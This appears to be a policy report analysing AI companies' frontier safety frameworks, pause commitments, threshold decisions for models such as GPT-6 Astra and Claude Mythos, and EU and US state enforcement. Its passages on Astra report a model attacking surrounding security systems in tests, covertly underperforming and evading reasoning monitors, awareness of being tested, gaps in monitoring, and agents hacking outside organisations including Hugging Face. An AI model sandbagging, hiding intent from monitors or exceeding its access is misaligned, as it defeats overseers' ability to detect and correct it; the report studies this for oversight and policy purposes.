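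OpenAI could defend this in two ways. It could say that it did not confirm Astra was at the Critical level until 1 September. It could also argue that the new controls were the standard the rule called for, so development that met them could continue. Both readings are plausible, but together they mean that a rule to "halt further development" may stop little development. In its September announcement, OpenAI said that safeguards for such a model had to protect against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, both during development and before deployment. This was more specific than the 2025 rule, which didn't describe a Critical standard.

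Meta has softened its rule for halting development. The AGORA policy database's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* dates the company's first framework to 3 February 2025. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* reports that Meta would stop development if a system reached critical risk, and limit access to a small number of experts. Meta's second framework replaced this rule with "Develop with Mitigations".

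The change is smaller than it looks, because the first version also depended on whether Meta could mitigate the risk. The second version's threshold is easier to reach, as noted earlier. Meta acknowledges that the security a critical-risk model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need wider access to the model. A critical rating could therefore still stop work for a while.

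Under Meta's first framework, the default was to stop development if Meta could not mitigate a critical risk. The second framework's table of thresholds allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but the accompanying text requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta should use the stricter wording in both places, since an executive who wanted to continue would probably cite the table.

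### How Anthropic replaced its pause commitment

Anthropic once had the industry's best-known rule for halting development or deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, quotes the company's earlier description of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise to the public "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under that policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required mitigations in place before a model reached the next capability level.

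The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic widened before it removed the promise itself.

| Version | Rule on pausing | Exception or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if the required mitigations are not ready | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Same | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent mitigations |
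| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Neither situation covers a close race with a careless competitor |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Same | Anthropic may consider pausing in other situations too |

The exception in version 2.0 was already large. It would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever a less careful competitor was about to catch up, though Anthropic promised in that case to press the US government for regulation. Williams and Freund argue that version 3.0 mainly changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong mitigations and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

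One of Anthropic's three reasons was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic also found that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

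Its third reason was that one company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights from theft. The report describes its highest security level, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible", and says that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

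The third reason is the strongest, because a company that has to meet an impossible standard before it can resume may have to pause for years. The first is weaker, because ambiguous evidence makes it harder to persuade a government but can also be a reason for caution. Anthropic had already introduced safeguards for biology without proof that they were necessary. Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have led to very costly mitigations or a pause.

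Anthropic has replaced the general promise with commitments for three scenarios. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises | When a delay can end |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed | When it has that argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
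| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed | When it matches them, as far as it can tell |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better mitigation that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | No delay required |

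In the first scenario, Anthropic can restart without having made its model any safer. Suppose it is nine months ahead of its nearest competitor and needs 12 months to contain the risk. It would work on safety until its lead was no longer significant, and could then resume with the work unfinished. Still, several months of safety work could be valuable, and a company without such a rule might not do it.

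None of the scenarios requires a delay if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor. This is an important omission because Anthropic considers such a race likely enough to prepare for. The scenarios also require clear evidence that nobody else is close, or strong evidence that every competitor is careful, which Anthropic would rarely have because companies keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its judgement.

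The definition of "highly capable" leaves another gap. A model could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen without being able to automate AI research. Such a model would cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but neither scenario that can lead to a delay would apply. Anthropic promises certain protections for such a model whatever its competitors do, but Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not provide them.

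Version 3.0 had no general statement about pausing outside these scenarios. Anthropic added one in April, and the current version states that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. It doesn't specify what would lead Anthropic to pause in those cases.

The Seoul commitments are still in effect and make no exception for a competitor's behaviour. Anthropic could reply that it chooses its own thresholds and may take other developers into account when it sets them. If every signatory did so, the promise not to develop a model would mean very little. Measure 4.2 also still applies to any developer that has signed the EU's code, whatever its own policy requires.

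### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI kept its rule to halt at the Critical level but lets itself relax its safeguards when a competitor has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to show that they are.

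The clause is usefully narrower than Anthropic's policy, since OpenAI has to point to something a competitor has already done, while Anthropic dropped its commitment because of what competitors might do. The public notice also gives critics something specific to check.

The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but the minimum it sets depends on how protective the least careful competitor is. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attackers and a competitor's stop 20%. OpenAI could weaken its own until they stop only 25% and still be more protective. Only the limit on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI judges for itself whether the increase in risk is meaningful.

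If the competitor improves its safeguards, the clause requires OpenAI to stay ahead. But if the competitor withdraws its model, the clause doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards, even though the reason for lowering them is gone. A time limit on the lower standard, for example 90 days, would fix this, because OpenAI would then have to show again that the competitor's model was still available and still poorly protected.

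The clause also covers Critical models, so OpenAI could apparently use it to weaken the standard it must meet before resuming development. That would be hard to justify, because even if a competitor's unsafe product already gives attackers the same help as OpenAI's would, it doesn't make an OpenAI model less likely to break out of OpenAI's test environment.

### The argument against pausing alone

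Anthropic's main argument for changing its policy is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong mitigations, the least careful would set the pace. The argument has four premises:

1. The risk to society depends on what all developers do together.
2. If a careful developer pauses, less careful ones will continue and soon have equally capable models.
3. The developer that pauses will lose much of its ability to do safety research and influence the others.
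4. This loss will do more harm than the pause prevents.

The first premise is plainly true. The second depends on how close the competitors are and how they react, but it is plausible for a pause that lasts years. The third is also more convincing for a long pause than a short one. A company that stops its largest training run for a few weeks can still study the models it has, as OpenAI did in August.

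The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Suppose, with invented figures, that the careful developer's next model would add a 1% chance of catastrophe and a careless competitor's would add 3%. If the careful developer pauses, the total risk is 3%. If it continues and its safety research lowers the competitor's risk to 2.5%, the total is about 3.5%, so it should have paused. To justify continuing, its research and influence would have to lower the competitor's risk to below 2%. If continuing also pushed the competitor to work faster and test less, the research and influence would have to offset that added risk too.

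Nobody has measured how much one company's safety research reduces the risk from another company's models. The argument could be right, but a developer that relies on it should estimate this effect and the harm from falling behind.

One reply is that a promise that gives way to competition is not binding, because competition is the main reason a company would want to break it. In the online debate after version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, critics added that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the rule whenever it becomes inconvenient. Some recalled that Anthropic employees had described the old policy as a firm promise. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and did not correct that impression.

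Defenders answer that an honest statement of intent is better than a promise the company would not keep. Williams and Freund consider three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which might have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and relied on the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Their first reaction was rather negative, but the new Risk Reports and safety goals made them more positive.

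Their preference is reasonable if those are the only options. But they also recognise that, even without a pause, the old promise made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, because everyone would see that the company had broken its word. If Anthropic instead admitted a high risk in a Risk Report and justified the release anyway, it would probably face less of an outcry.

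Another reply is that every company can use the same argument. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each believe they are more careful than the others, each has a reason to continue, and none will stop even if all would prefer a joint pause. Critics also pointed out that a careful developer becomes careless if it skips the same precautions as its careless competitors to match their speed.

Defenders doubt that the companies are in this position, because they think some competitors do not want a joint pause and would take advantage of anyone else's. They may be right, but that is a reason to make a pause conditional on others joining rather than to give up on one. Anthropic's second scenario is a step in this direction. It would be more useful if companies agreed in advance on the thresholds, the evidence each would share, and who would check it.

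*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary published on 1 December, reports a similar proposal from OpenAI, under which developers would agree on a series of capability limits and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Like Anthropic, OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and it says its own pause in training and testing hurt its competitive position. But the proposal leaves open the two things a stop rule most needs, which are where the first threshold would be and how a developer would pass it.

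A third reply is that a pause could prompt regulation. Williams and Freund argue that giving up money by pausing would be a credible sign that a company takes the danger seriously, and that this could lead others to act. Defenders of the new policy expect the opposite in the current political climate. They think a company that paused alone would look alarmist, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. They also argue that a company near the front of a race is in a better position to call for everyone to slow down.

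There is little evidence either way. OpenAI's two-week pause was too short and covered too little of its work to test either prediction. A pause would probably persuade more people if it followed a serious incident and the company published the evidence than if it was based on ambiguous test scores. Williams and Freund also point out that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation than it has.

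Anthropic has also lost some trust over the change, so people may be less willing to rely on its remaining promises. Williams and Freund understand this scepticism, although they largely accept Anthropic's reasons. They think Anthropic's chance of rebuilding trust depends on whether it keeps to the new policy.

Besides the three options that Williams and Freund consider, a company could make pausing the default and allow exceptions only in public, much as a US federal agency must report a waiver when it runs a high-impact system without a required safeguard. If a model reached a threshold before its mitigations were ready, work would stop unless the board voted to continue. The board would have to name the competing model that justified the exception, publish an outside reviewer's opinion on whether the added risk was small, and vote again after 90 days. The company could still respond to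 a reckless competitor, but it would have to defend that decision each time.

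## What companies did when a model reached a threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to decide what to do with models that had, or might have, reached a dangerous level of ability. In the cases described here, they added mitigations, limited who could use the most dangerous abilities, or delayed a launch by a few weeks, but neither company abandoned a release.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, though it had not confirmed this. Its policy required ASL-3 protections for models above that threshold, and Anthropic applied them as a precaution. It added filters that block a narrow range of questions about such weapons, tightened security around the model's weights, and released the model to the public on 22 May.

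Eight days earlier, Anthropic had changed the security standard it was about to apply. The old text listed only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" as thieves that ASL-3 security did not have to stop. The new text listed both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision and recorded it in its public log, but the change is important because insiders may already have some access to the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic deserves credit for acting without proof of danger, but it lowered the standard just before it had to meet it.

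### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a large increase in hacking ability in Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company seems to have relied on its own judgement. It did not release the model to the general public, but gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so they could secure their own software.

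Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The jump in exploitation is still a good reason to restrict access at first, because many known flaws stay unpatched for months, and a model that quickly turns them into working attacks leaves defenders less time to fix them.

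The general public waited about two months for a model of this class, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A user whose harmless question sets off one of these safeguards can still get an answer, though probably a worse one.

Two weeks before that release, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The log entry includes no comparison of any model's rating under the old and new wording. As with Opus 4, the timing does not prove a motive, but comparing Fable 5's rating under both wordings would have removed the doubt.

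Anthropic has kept the two-track arrangement. On 1 September it launched Fable 5.1 alongside Mythos 5.1, which it reserved for hand-picked organisations, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI announced a similar restriction the same day. The post concludes that every lab now has a model the public can't use, but two companies are too few to support that claim.

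### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published far more about GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. It assigned that level after a security breach involving other OpenAI models. The dates below come from the company's announcements.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found or did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded in the evening that it could not rule out the Critical level |
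| 7 August | Announced the finding and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that many Astra workloads, and its largest planned training run, were still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days |

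Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI declined on 1 September to give a date for the release. The release came two days later. OpenAI had been preparing for a Critical rating since 7 August, so the mitigations had taken weeks.

### The evidence for a Critical rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two tests in this table.

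| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software similar to OpenAI's own internal defences | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks, counting any success | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

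Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated because the flaws were old enough to appear in the training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it recalled.

OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. This is stronger evidence than the perfect score, since Astra could not have memorised those two flaws.

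The most important tests used a browser and an operating system, both widely used and well defended. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

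Irregular's results were less alarming. Some of Astra's successful attacks exploited previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no attack succeed against a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven of the hardest FrontierCyber challenges.

OpenAI rated the model Critical, against its own commercial interest, although it could have used these results to argue for a High rating. One route to the Critical level requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's detailed examples covered one browser and one operating system.

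### What OpenAI delayed, and for how long

Several delays overlapped in August, and press accounts tended to treat them as one. Fortune (2026) and OpenAI both date the two-week training pause from the security breach, so the Critical finding did not cause it, although the pause covered some of Astra's training.

In response to the finding itself, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and that safety and alignment research would move first. This order was sensible because the company needed that research to decide whether the other work could resume.

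OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August. This run was for future versions of Astra, so the delay affected later models more than the one released in September. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

It is unclear how long the release was delayed, because OpenAI had not announced a launch date. The launch came exactly four weeks after the evening of the first finding, and the company would have needed some of that time for ordinary testing anyway.

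OpenAI continued development without first publishing the Critical standard that its halt rule calls for. Compliant work on Astra went on throughout August. On 1 September, four days into the large training run, OpenAI set out what safeguards at this level had to achieve.

OpenAI says it put new requirements in place before restarting that run, and its framework does not oblige it to publish them, so it may have followed the rule. But the September text describes aims without specific pass criteria, so outsiders could not check whether Astra had met the standard or OpenAI had adjusted it so that Astra would pass.

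### Mitigations inside the company and for the public

For its own use of Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted access to them. A new version had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of limited use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI also extended its training monitors to all of Astra's work with tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used for the model activity it covered.

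The public version has the same underlying abilities but refuses most advanced requests. The *System Card* measures the difference between standard access and Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders.

| Request | Completed with standard access | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Create a working demonstration of an attack | 2.4% | 92% |
| Carry out an authorised test attack | 7.4% | 76.9% |

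OpenAI first gave the advanced abilities to a small group of testers and planned to expand Daybreak Blue afterwards. Individual members must turn on extra account security, because anyone who stole a password could otherwise get the same access. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

These limits work only if users can't persuade the model to ignore them. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to do that, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate overstates the danger to the public because the test left out the filters and monitors that surround the released model.

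Four private companies tested OpenAI's full set of safeguards, looking for a way around them that worked across many requests and left the model's abilities intact, but none found one. OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get the model to help develop attacks, and the company added mitigations against them. It acknowledges that some methods of this kind probably exist for any such model.

To guard against harmful actions by the model itself, OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. But the monitor runs alongside the model, so an action can do damage before the monitor reacts. Some developers connect to Astra in a way that treats each request separately. OpenAI still checks these requests, but it cannot link them or pause the conversation automatically.

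### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In one test, the company gave each model very difficult or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, according to OpenAI, and Astra never did. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives 48% for Sol in a test it describes in similar terms.)

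A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the *System Card* that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside Astra's awareness of being tested. OpenAI should have included this caveat in the first version, because customers were already relying on the document.

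OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at hiding its intentions when told to. In one experiment, researchers told both models to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. In a similar experiment with programming tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

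This weakens two parts of the case for release. The first is monitoring, which is OpenAI's second layer of defence against harmful actions by the model, after alignment training. The second is Astra's placement below the Critical level for biology. OpenAI placed it there because it did not reach the provisional threshold on any of the four tests for that level, but covert underperformance could have produced those scores.

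Two findings make these experiments less alarming. Astra hid its underperformance only when researchers told it to evade detection. When it tried to conceal long calculations, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time, and a complicated plan would probably need reasoning that long. OpenAI disclosed both the evasion and this apparent limit on it at launch, in its *Safety overview* (2026).

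The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested some of the same abilities. It asked Astra to follow a rule about what its written reasoning could contain, and Astra complied 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute concluded that Astra's abilities could help it evade monitoring. But the institute had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and did not measure whether Astra actually evades monitors. OpenAI should have given the institute time to finish the agent tests before the launch, since they were the closest to real use.

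### Who approved Astra, and what outsiders made of it

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal Safeguards Report, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public *System Card* summarises that report and leaves out details that could help attackers. Outside testers contributed evidence, but their approval was not required for the release.

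Early commentary was mostly about the slowdown. In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had held back because of what its own AI could do. Anthropic had already restricted the release of Mythos Preview in April, so the claim fits slowing development better than restricting release. Constantin also asked whether OpenAI had acted too late, given that its containment had failed with less capable models.

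Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had said days earlier that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. Axios called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Sam Altman had commented that OpenAI would act if capabilities outpaced safety, and Axios took this as a sign that Astra was misaligned. OpenAI's August announcements do not support that reading. In them, OpenAI gave Astra's hacking ability and the security breach as the reasons, and said it wanted more evidence of alignment before it expanded training.

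After the launch, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* credited OpenAI with doing more than rating the model and releasing it, but pointed out that risks remained, as monitoring a model's reasoning was becoming harder just as it became more important.

### GPT-6.2 Astra crosses another threshold

In September, OpenAI placed Astra below its High level for AI self-improvement. Eleven weeks later, it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had reached that level (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released outside the company, and it was also at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

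OpenAI's framework generally allows the release of a model rated High if it has adequate safeguards. The company increased its monitoring and alignment checks, and applied similar controls to internal and public use. Its tests also showed that the new model was easier than its predecessor to talk into breaking the rules, so the company adjusted what the model would refuse, which only partly solved the problem.

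Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached the High level. He doubted that the added measures would be enough when it mattered most, and he saw no plan to address the model's growing ability to evade monitoring. The second criticism is more serious, because OpenAI had said in September that it took this trend seriously, yet the next model was even better at evading monitoring in some tests.

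### Did the rules work?

| Model | Finding | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out a threshold for chemical and biological weapons | General release with stronger protections |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A leap in hacking ability, for which Anthropic had no threshold | Narrowed to selected organisations |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same class of model as Mythos | General release, with some requests sent to a weaker model |
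| GPT-6 Astra | Critical for cybersecurity | Delayed by up to four weeks, then general release with advanced hacking abilities restricted |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | High for self-improvement, Critical for cybersecurity | Released with more monitoring |

GPT-6 Astra provides the strongest case that the rules worked. OpenAI announced its doubts within a day, while it still had no proof. It then paused work, paid for expensive monitoring, kept the most dangerous abilities from most users and published results that embarrassed it. Without a threshold written years earlier, its staff would have had to argue for each of these steps from scratch, close to a launch. Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4 also shows that a threshold can lead to stronger protections before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous.

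There is a case that the companies bent their rules. Some development of Astra continued throughout the "halt". OpenAI wrote its requirements while the model was on hold, and the people who wanted to release it decided that it had met them. OpenAI was also planning to revise the framework while applying it. Anthropic changed relevant wording shortly before two of its releases, and its most restrictive decision, on Mythos Preview, was not based on a threshold.

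Vague rules also make it hard to show that a company has broken them. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaching its own safety commitments with a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The thresholds worked well as triggers for mitigations and disclosure, but there is little evidence that they can stop a release. The companies might have had good reasons to go ahead in all five cases. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company's rule could ever block a release unless they know what test result would do so. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts designed to get around its cyber safeguards, but it did not say whether a rate of 80% would have blocked the release. It could set a minimum rate for its next model before testing begins.

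## What the law requires and can enforce

The company decided for itself whether it had followed its own rules in all five of those releases. The law is beginning to limit that freedom. California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own frontier safety framework, and New York will be able to do so from January 2027. The European Commission can demand a developer's evidence, test its model and, in extreme cases, ask it to take the model off the market. But none of these laws appears to set a level of risk above which a release is illegal.

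### The EU's duties and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model currently falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), according to CSET (2025). Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against digital and physical attacks. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

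The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough. The Code of Practice gives more detail, but it is voluntary, and developers can show that they meet Article 55 in other ways. Signing is attractive because, as CSET explains, regulators will presume that a developer that follows the Code complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

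Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. When the Code came out in July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral expressed support for it. Meta announced it would not sign, but it still has to meet Article 55.

A developer that signs the Code will use its own safety framework, including the risk criteria it chose, as its main evidence that it complies with the Act, which is binding. If the developer ignored its framework, it would lose its easiest defence, though any fine would be for breaking the Act, not the Code.

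The Code also makes it harder to change a framework quietly. A developer must have its framework in place at least two weeks before launch and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days. If a developer loosened a threshold just before launch, officials could see the change and ask about it.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It prefers to start with what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and a provider discuss how to improve the provider's practices. If that fails, the office can request information, obtain access to the model to run its own tests, and require mitigations. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

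The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company can also be fined just for refusing to supply information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

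In September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. A recall would achieve little, though, once people have downloaded a model's weights.

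### How the AI Office has used its powers

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports what the Commission wanted to know about safety:

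- how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor a model's use after release

More than 30 companies had to answer questions about copyright, according to Euractiv. Some less detailed accounts, such as Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, give the impression that the questions were about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the safety request did not go to every provider because the office was already in close contact with some of them.

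In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The power to request information is useful because a voluntary disclosure contains only what the company chooses to include. By early December, however, requests for information were the only enforcement reported, with no fine or restriction on any model.

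The office may not have enough people to check the answers thoroughly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. METR assigned six people to examine Anthropic's internal evidence. At that rate, the unit could cover six developers at once, which might be enough for the leading companies but would leave nobody for the rest. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

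### Does the Act cover unreleased models?

The Commission can restrict or withdraw only models that are on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. The Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market. Together, these definitions suggest that the duties on testing, security and incident reports begin only at release.

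The Act could also be read more widely, to cover models still in development. The Commission tells companies to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which would be odd if the Act did not apply to development. OpenAI and Anthropic also have other models on the European market, and the AI Office can certainly ask how they manage the risks of those.

However, the definitions are more direct evidence of what the Act covers, so a court could well side with the companies. If it did, developers would have no duty under Article 55 to contain a model during the months when they know least about what it can do. The EU could close this gap by amending the definition so that the security and incident duties start when a company begins training a model above the computing threshold.

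### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models. The table compares their main requirements.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 operations | Same | Nearly identical definition |
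| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same, but the framework must describe the company's methods "in detail" | A safety framework and safety reports |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Reporting required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Similar enforcement |
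| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The source for California's deadlines and penalty is the law firm ZwillGen, and the source for New York's is the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The comparison with Illinois relies mainly on MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, which describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in all three states as nearly identical. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the audits start in 2028.

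California's law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The words "comply with" make a company's voluntary policy legally binding. If OpenAI's framework requires certain safeguards for a model rated High and OpenAI releases one without them, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its capability thresholds, applies mitigations, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of internal use. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

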